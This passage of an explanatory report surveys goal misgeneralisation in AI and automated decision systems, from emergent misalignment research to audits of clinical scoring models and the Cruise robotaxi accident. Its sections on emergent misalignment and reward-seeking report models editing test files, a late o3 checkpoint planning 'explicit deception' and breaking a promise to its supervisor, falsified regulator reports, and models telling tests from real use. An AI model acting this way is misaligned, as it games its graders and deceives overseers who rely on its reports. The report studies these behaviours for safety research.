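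The model handled sums with one or three unknowns well, so it had learned more than a fixed routine of asking two questions. But when a user asked for 6 + 2, it responded, "What's 6?", even though the prompt instructed it to give the value once all the variables were known. It answered 8 after the user replied that 6 was 6. Shah and colleagues describe the learned goal as asking at least one question before answering. All 10 examples were consistent with both this goal and the intended one, and only a sum with no unknowns could distinguish them.

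The harm here is an unnecessary question, but the case shows that a change of context can expose a wrong goal even in a model trained without a reward. It also meets Shah and colleagues' requirement that the system be capable of the right behaviour, since the model could do the arithmetic.

InstructGPT's advice on stealing from a grocery store is harder to interpret. GPT-3, the earlier model, answered the same prompt with more questions, including how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee. The comparison suggests that training on human preferences taught the model to answer questions, but it does not show whether the feedback on harmful questions was correct. The raters had instructions to put helpfulness first and may have rewarded such answers. If they did, the model was doing what its feedback taught it, and the case is not goal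 misgeneralisation.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Gopher carried a habit from one kind of sum to another. Researchers later found that training a model on a single narrow task can change its behaviour almost everywhere. Betley, Tan and colleagues named this *emergent misalignment* in 2025 and published a further account in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, by giving the finished model a short period of extra training on writing insecure code. It then produced harmful answers to prompts unrelated to code. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the rate of such answers as about 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the later GPT-4.1.

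The effect also occurs with training data other than code and in models not made by OpenAI. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes the same procedure applied to Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, with risky financial advice as the training data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. These figures compare the model before and after the extra training, so on their own they do not show how much of the change came from the bad advice and how much would have come from any further training on finance.

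Emergent misalignment may not require harmful examples. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that Jørgenvåg and colleagues found it after reinforcement learning with rewards that had no harmful content. The paper also reports that reward hacking can lead to emergent misalignment, both in tasks that researchers built for the purpose and in production reinforcement learning, as MacDiarmid and colleagues found in November 2025.

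The last result matters most for ordinary developers, who would not deliberately train a model on insecure code but may well reward a hack by accident. A mistake in the reward for one task could then affect the model's behavior in tasks where the reward was correct.

These experiments have the same underlying problem as the CoinRun result, although here the training taught something broader than the task instead of a different goal. "Write insecure code" and "behave badly in general" both fit training examples that contain only code. Soligo and colleagues later argued, in work that *Knowingly Wrong* also covers, that models learn the broad version because the training algorithm finds it more easily than the narrow one. Shah and colleagues expected this kind of inductive bias to determine which goal a model learns.

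Soligo and colleagues found that training models on different kinds of bad advice produced nearly the same pattern of change in their internal activity. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers added such a pattern to a well-behaved version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B model, and up to 50% of its answers became misaligned. Removing the pattern from a misaligned version removed the misalignment.

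A model that passes general tests after a repair may still behave badly in some contexts. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tried mixing harmless data into the training, adding harmless training afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour openly during training. All three could hide the bad behaviour from general tests, but it returned when a prompt resembled the original training. A developer who tested such a model with everyday questions would therefore miss the problem, and a user could trigger it with a request that happened to look like the training data.

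The percentages are hard to compare because they depend on which questions researchers ask and what they count as misaligned. Bad financial advice, dishonesty and hostility to people are different faults. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes a benchmark that separates kinds of emergent misalignment instead of combining them into one rate.

### Measuring whether a model aims at its grader

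A model that is rewarded for a hack can learn a specific trick, such as editing a test file, or it can learn to work out what its grader (the program or reward model that scores its output) will reward. A model that learns the second is *reward-seeking*, and its wrong goal is especially hard to correct. Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels helped because an agent that ran to the wall then lost reward. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward earns full reward in every situation the grader scores, so more varied training may not change its goal.

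In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research found a way to separate the two goals without changing the training. They gave two copies of the same model opposite information about what the grader rewards. Any difference in how the copies behaved showed how much the model's behaviour depended on the grader.

Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned each copy of the model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and academic papers, all written as if the claim about the grader's preference were true. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI system acting on it, so the models had no example to imitate. Stating the preference in the prompt would not have worked well, because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test. In one transcript, a model chose the style that users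 wanted because it expected graders to reward that choice. "Belief" here means that a model answers and acts as though the claim were true.

In an early version of the method, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European Union law required a certain coding style. The method failed because the model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and so adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns what its grader rewards might conclude that users want the same thing, and follow the grader to serve the users.

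The final version prevents this by setting the grader against somebody else. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards feature f and users want the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the first and second copies produce f, then

gap = R₁ − R₂

A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the users. Because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to change, Højmark and colleagues mostly report the difference in log-odds, which is log(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − log(R₂/(1 − R₂)).

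They began with three coding style choices that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They set four parties against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, which had little relevance to coding and served as a control. They ran every combination on four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, copies saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. This took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint, which they tested on 14 sets of coding tasks.

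Averaged over those tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party opposed it. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed much less, so the later models had not just become more responsive to documents about authority in general. The rise was clear on short programming problems and on a task about a promise, but mixed on two other sets of tasks, and the researchers do not know why. They concluded that neither better absorption of the documents nor more room to recall them in longer reasoning explained the rise.

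### Keeping a promise when the grader rewards it

Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with honesty because using quotation marks is harmless. In the new task, a model must promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish its work. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

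| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure, noted that the grader would run the tests, and planned what it called "explicit deception". It then made the promise and broke it without telling the supervisor. In a second task, where a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to a regulator, the gap was also small early in training and large later.

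The late checkpoint already broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before the researchers gave it any documents, so the documents did not make an honest model dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, lowering the rate to 9%. A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that training had made the model honest, when its honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

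### Checking the measure on known cases

Because the aims of commercial models aren't known in advance, Højmark and colleagues also tested the measure on models whose aims they had some reason to know. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the measure correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, however, it showed the version trained to please users slightly favouring the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader, but the result makes the absolute size of a gap less trustworthy than a change in it.

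Højmark and colleagues ran a better check on two models they had not trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 for passing coding tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. On one style feature in the short problems, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b took up reward hacking more strongly. The documents never mentioned test files, which suggests that these models had learned something more general than editing them.

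This supports the idea that a reward hack can spread beyond the task in which a model learned it, but it does not show that every model that hacks becomes reward-seeking. A model can instead learn a habit of skipping difficult tests, and the small change in Kimi fits this explanation.

The main limitation is that the o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so the 87% figure does not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The experiment also cannot show how much safety training would have reduced that figure. The rise over time comes from a single training run, mostly on short and simple tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the measure worked, so a gap near zero in a new model could mean either that the model is not reward-seeking or that the documents had little effect.

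Evidence from newer models is less direct. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 suggested that it was aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned. This does not show that the model was trying to satisfy the grader, since a model may represent its grader and still do what the user wants. But in another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, changing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

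Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier. For a reward-seeking model that can tell the difference, moving from a test to real use would be a context shift, from a setting with a grader to one without. Højmark and colleagues expect such a model to behave worse without a grader, but they did not test this, because they changed what the models had learned about the grader's preferences and not whether a grader was present.

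## Audits of decision systems in use

Hospitals, courts and lenders use automated scores to help decide whom to treat, detain or lend to. Most of these scoring systems are much simpler than a language model. They turn a person's records into a score, and staff act when the score passes a threshold. An audit compares the scores with an outcome the developers did not train the system to predict, and repeats the comparison for different groups, places or periods. If people with equal scores have very unequal needs, the score measures something other than need.

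Auditors seldom control how a system is trained, so they usually have to infer the cause of a fault from records. Often the cause could be plain inaccuracy rather than a misspecified goal.

### A health score that predicted spending

Many US health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs and use commercial algorithms to choose them. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital and included their algorithm scores, diagnoses, test results and costs. The hospital automatically put forward everyone who scored above the 97th percentile.

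Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score and showed more signs of uncontrolled illness. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The algorithm was good at predicting how much a patient's care would cost the following year, and care for Black and white patients with equal scores went on to cost about the same. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for equally ill white patients, largely because Black patients had less access to it. A low predicted cost could therefore mean either good health or too little treatment.

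An invented example shows how a perfect prediction can produce this bias. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $4,000 of treatment a year in group A but $3,000 in group B, whose members find it harder to see a doctor. Each group has 100 patients with two conditions, 100 with three, 100 with four and 100 with five. The algorithm predicts every patient's cost exactly, and the programme accepts anyone whose predicted cost is at least $12,000 a year.

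| Conditions | Cost in group A | Accepted? | Cost in group B | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $8,000 | No | $6,000 | No |
| 3 | $12,000 | Yes | $9,000 | No |
| 4 | $16,000 | Yes | $12,000 | Yes |
| 5 | $20,000 | Yes | $15,000 | Yes |

Group A gets 300 of the 500 places, although the two groups are equally ill. A check of the cost predictions would find no errors in either group, but an audit of illness would find that patients with a score of $12,000 have three conditions in group A and four in group B. If the programme ranked people by their number of conditions and drew lots among those with three, each group would get about 250 places.

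Black patients made up 17.7% of those the hospital automatically put forward for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise that share to 46.5%. They simulated this by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill.

They also tested a more practical repair by training new models on the same kind of data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% of patients when the label was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm's manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost and health. In the manufacturer's national data, Black patients' excess illness relative to white patients with the same scores was 84% smaller with this label.

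Changing only the label changed who qualified, so the label was a cause of the bias. The fault was goal misspecification. Capability failure is a poor explanation because the algorithm predicted its target accurately for both races. As in the theorems on incomplete proxies, the specified goal left out something that mattered, here illness that nobody had paid to treat. The context shift was between groups of patients, as cost was a better measure of need among people who could easily get care. The audit did not measure how much the overlooked patients' health suffered, which would depend on how well the programme worked.

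### When the outcome is also a proxy

The quality of an audit is limited by the outcome it uses to judge the system. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, a system that scores defendants on their risk of committing another crime. ProPublica checked whether more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, faced new charges within two years. Among those who did not, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The developer replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend.

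Both findings can be true. When one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending, an imperfect score generally cannot have equal error rates for both groups and also indicate the same likelihood of recorded reoffending in each. But new charges depend on where police patrol and whom they arrest as well as on who commits crimes. If police are more likely to catch Black offenders, a score can predict new charges equally well for both races and still exaggerate the risk that Black defendants pose. Obermeyer and colleagues could check costs against laboratory results, but ProPublica had no comparable record of crimes that did not lead to charges.

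### Sepsis alerts and the first outside test

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before the condition is obvious. Epic Systems, which supplies health-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100.

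According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic trained its sepsis prediction model on cases identified from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who tested the model, objected that this trained the model to predict the cases clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. Clinicians sometimes miss sepsis, and a warning would help most in those cases.

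In 2021, Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues published their test, which covered more than 38,000 hospital stays at the university's own medical centre and used a definition of sepsis closer to the one US health agencies use. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

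Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the model produced alerts for 18% of patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who developed sepsis. Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the missed patients without its help. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic disputed the conclusions. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes its reply, in which the company argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid response team, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also pointed out that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. In Healthcare Innovation's account, the company also cited a study of 11,500 patients at another health system that associated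 use of the model with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis.

The point about the 183 patients is fair, since catching a few more cases could save lives. The point about the threshold is weaker, because raising it reduces false alarms but makes the model miss more cases, and the AUROC already covers every possible threshold. Singh attributed the difference to how the two sides defined sepsis and its onset, not to an error in Epic's analysis, so the dispute is partly about what the model's goal should have been.

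### More alerts for fewer patients

The arrival of COVID-19 was a sudden context shift for the same model. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at hospitals in four health systems, with at most one per patient per day. They compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it.

| | Before | After |
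|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But cancellations alone cannot explain the increase in alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have caused an alert, the alert rate would have risen only to 14%, and the total number of alerts would not have risen. The rest of the increase must have come from new, sicker patients or from the model responding differently to their records.

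Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which the model performed about as well at distinguishing among patients with COVID-19 as among patients without it. The model may therefore have ranked patients no worse than before, while a threshold chosen for one mix of patients produced more alerts than the staff caring for another could handle. Even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their responses around bacterial infections. The alert counts are good evidence that a context shift can disrupt a deployed system, but they do not show that the system had the wrong goal.

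### Predicting sepsis or predicting the doctor

If the model relied on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, its accuracy should fall once those signs are removed. Kamran and colleagues tested this on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. The signs they used were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and tests for lactate, which can build up in the blood during sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis.

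They then calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time counting only scores from before a certain point.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, flagged patients were about as likely to have sepsis as the average patient. So the same model could appear excellent or useless depending on which scores an auditor counted. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the data probably encoded clinicians' suspicions, perhaps unintentionally. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that several organisations had studied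 the model in clinical use and reported that it benefited patients.

Epic's label made clinicians' recognition of sepsis part of the specified goal, so the fault looks like misspecification. It resembles the hypothetical code checker that learned to predict the engineer's opinion instead of whether the code was correct. But early prediction is also difficult because less information is available. Patients' records had a median of 22 clinical orders at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when the patient met the definition of sepsis.

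To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, over the same interval in which Epic's fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. The larger fall suggests that Epic's model depended partly on clinicians' behaviour. However, the comparison model's AUROC fell even though it did not use their orders, so a lack of information may account for more than half of Epic's drop. Capability failure explains the poor early warnings at least as well as a wrong goal does, though a wrong goal better explains why the model appeared to perform so well on ordinary tests.

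The results also come from a single hospital, and the model did better elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests. Different ways of counting scores explain part of that range, but differences between patients also contribute. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions.

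### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Hospitals can train it on their own patients, and it is trained to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition, instead of by billing codes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model on the same visits. When they counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the new model's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so it no longer seems to depend heavily on clinicians' suspicions.

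False alarms remain common. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Reaching that 60% required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. After accounting for differences in sepsis rates, the researchers found no age, sex, racial or ethnic group for which the model did notably worse.

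The high AUROC partly reflects which patients the tests included. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new model on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. About two thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and very few of them had sepsis. The overall AUROC was 0.89, but it was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Separating the mildly ill from the severely ill is easier than finding sepsis among the severely ill, which is where doctors need more help.

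Dutta and colleagues also found that the model's AUROC depended on the definition of sepsis. It was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals and 0.85 under the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. Under Sepsis-3, counting only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics made no difference, but counting only those from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. The model may still benefit from the clinical suspicion that a lactate order reflects, although the restriction may also have changed which patients remained in the comparison.

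Both 2026 tests share a weakness with the COMPAS audit. Under Sepsis-3, an infection counts only if clinicians order cultures and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis was never treated are not counted as cases. Alerts can also affect the label, because a doctor who sees one may order the tests and drugs that count toward it. Dutta and colleagues avoided this second problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not hide the scores, but they found that recorded sepsis rates stayed level after the hospitals changed models.

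The new label may also mark sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the onset time under Sepsis-3. A model could predict that onset time perfectly, two hours ahead, and still warn staff an average of five hours after these clinicians would have started treatment. Eight cases is a small sample, and clinicians may be more willing to recommend antibiotics in a written case than at the bedside. But the result suggests that Epic's revision improved the specified goal without fully matching it to the intended one.

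According to Wong, Currey and colleagues, Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used the original model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one.

### An X-ray model that recognised the hospital

Researchers who train their own models on hospital data can test causes more directly than auditors of a commercial product. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland and a network in Indiana. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

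A model trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH achieved an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 was misleading even for the hospitals that supplied the training data, because the model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Recognising an image's source helped greatly when the test included images from both places. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, regardless of what their lungs looked like, scored 0.861.

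A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of images from those two sites. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital.

To test whether models exploited this, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two sites. They varied how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sites while keeping the overall rate at 5%.

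| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUROC at the same two sites | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the models scored higher on data from the hospitals where they were trained, but not in Indiana. This experiment shows that the difference between hospitals inflated the scores. It is weaker evidence that the shortcut made the models worse elsewhere, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The original model trained on both sites actually did better in Indiana than models trained on either site alone.

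The labels came from radiologists' reports, so the feedback rewarded the right task, if imperfectly. Mount Sinai's labels counted a case whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so part of the difference between hospitals came from how cases were labelled. The failure is closest to goal misgeneralisation, although "shortcut" describes it just as well, as it did for the tumour classifier that relied on rulers. In Indiana the shortcut no longer helped, and the model had only moderate skill at reading X-rays, an ordinary capability limit that the first test had not revealed.

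Training a separate model for each hospital might not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency department images from ward images every time, and pneumonia was more common among ward patients. Zech and colleagues realised only after looking through the images that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

More recent results suggest that models often lose accuracy at new sites, but unevenly. The 2025 review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that models lost up to 24% of their specificity at outside sites, so they wrongly flagged more healthy patients. Their sensitivity, the share of ill patients they detected, stayed above 85% in most outside tests.

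### Fairness at one hospital and the next

Developers who find bias in a system can try to remove it through training before release. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the improvement holds at another hospital in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to detect three conditions or report that an image showed no problem, then tested them on images from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

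The researchers measured unfairness as the gap between groups in the error most likely to delay treatment. For a disease, this was the share of patients with the disease that the model missed, and for the "no problem" task, it was the share of ill patients the model called healthy. With ordinary training, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 reached 30 percentage points. Models whose internal activity revealed more about a patient's age, race or sex tended to have larger gaps, which suggests they used these traits as shortcuts.

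Several training methods nearly closed the gaps in Boston with little loss of overall accuracy, but the gains in fairness did not reliably carry over to other sites. Yang and colleagues compared models' fairness in Boston with their fairness elsewhere for 16 combinations of a task and a patient trait. In five of them, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at the other sites. In three more, the correlation was positive but weak. The correlations ranged from 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age to −0.50 for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race. Overall accuracy carried over consistently.

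One model learned the "no problem" task from images taken at Stanford, where it wrongly cleared ill men and ill women at almost the same rate. On the Boston images, this error rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women, leaving a significant gap of 3.2 points. An uneven loss of capability explains this result without any change in the model's goal. The developers' fairness measure was itself a proxy, since it used equal error rates at Stanford to stand in for equal error rates wherever hospitals might use the model.

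Yang and colleagues then asked how a developer with data from only one site should choose between models. Models that encoded the least information about patients' traits had smaller fairness gaps at other sites than models chosen for having the smallest gap at the original site. So did models trained to remove that information. This is consistent with the idea that a shortcut learned at one hospital becomes unreliable at another. The advantage is an average over 42 combinations of site, task and trait, so it does not guarantee fairness at any particular hospital. Removing the information can also do harm when a trait affects the disease itself, as sex does in breast cancer.

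Equal error rates can conflict with accurate risk estimates, which doctors also need. On the "no problem" task, models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in how well their predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes. A predicted risk of 20% might then be accurate for one group and too low for another. ProPublica and the developer of COMPAS were divided by the same conflict, and choosing between the two kinds of fairness is part of specifying the goal. In 2024, Yang and colleagues noted that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require testing at outside hospitals before it cleared a clinical AI model, so a hospital could be the first to discover that a model that had been fair elsewhere was not fair for its own patients.

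## Investigations of accidents with commercial products

Accident investigations can find causes that error rates would not reveal, such as a mislabelled map or managers overruling an uneasy tester. Unlike an audit of a hospital model, which can compare thousands of patients, they do not provide an accident rate or a comparison across many cases. In the cases of Cruise, OpenAI and Zillow, much of the evidence also comes from the company whose product failed.

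### A robotaxi pulls over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise's staff dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the accident from the car's recordings.

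The pedestrian had crossed the Cruise car's lane against the signal and stopped in the next lane. A human-driven Nissan hit her there without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The table follows Exponent's reconstruction, with time zero at the moment the Cruise car struck her.

| Seconds | Event | Speed of Cruise's car |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian | 17.6 mph |
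| −0.78 | She lands in the lane of Cruise's car | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | Cruise's car begins to brake and steer away | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her, and its software registers a side impact | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Its wheel sensors indicate a fault, which triggers a stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

Cruise had designed its cars to reduce danger and disruption after a collision. According to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, the response depended on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car pulled over in many cases and stayed where it was in others. Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a busy lane blocks traffic and other drivers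 may hit it.

The software worked out the location of an impact from the last positions it had tracked. Just before this one, the car's laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore registered a side impact and chose to pull over; it would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over is supposed to end. But Cruise's map mislabelled the lane's edge, so after a twentieth of a second at a standstill the car set off to find a place to stop.

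One of the car's cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but never identified them or tracked their position. Her body held the car back enough to make a wheel spin. A check for mechanical faults eventually stopped the car because that wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. Koopman notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

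### Faulty perception or a faulty rule

According to Exponent, the root cause of the dragging was that the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the map error was a contributing factor. On this account, the accident was a capability failure, because Cruise's rules included the right response but the software's errors led to a different one. The car would have stayed still if the software had located the impact correctly, and probably also if the map had been correct.

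A more cautious rule would also have prevented the dragging, even if both errors had still occurred. After a collision, the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so the rule allowed the car to drive off after hitting a possible pedestrian as long as the impact seemed to be at the side. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for Cruise's remote staff, who connected to it within five seconds. He also argues that no car should move after a collision until it is clear that nobody is underneath. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would not have continued without investigating.

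Getting out of traffic was a proxy for safety, but a poor one when a person was under the car. To recognise that exception, the software had to locate her when its sensors had their poorest view of her. Faulty perception led the car to choose the wrong manoeuvre, and under the pull-over rule that single error was enough to cause the dragging. Perception explains more of the accident than the rule does, because Cruise had provided for an emergency stop and the software failed to recognise that it was needed. The accident is a poor example of goal misgeneralisation, since Cruise's engineers designed the pull-over response and the car did not learn it from feedback.

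Koopman suggests that public criticism of stalled robotaxis blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move out of the way quickly. This is conjecture, and outsiders can't check it because Cruise redacted much of Exponent's description of the criteria for pulling over.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Exponent concluded that the car might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would have avoided contact, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that. Koopman also objects that the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because its software predicted she would be out of the way in time.

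One accident is not enough to calculate how dangerous the pull-over rule was. After reviewing its driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Quinn Emanuel described the accident as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. In its *ODI Resume* (2025), however, NHTSA counted five collisions between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, three of them with injuries, and gave no mileage. None of these figures measures how many second crashes the cars avoided by pulling over.

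Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and wrote an update that would have kept the car still. The update changed the part of the software that both detects collisions and chooses the response, so it is unclear from the recall report whether Cruise improved the detection, the rule for choosing a response, or both.

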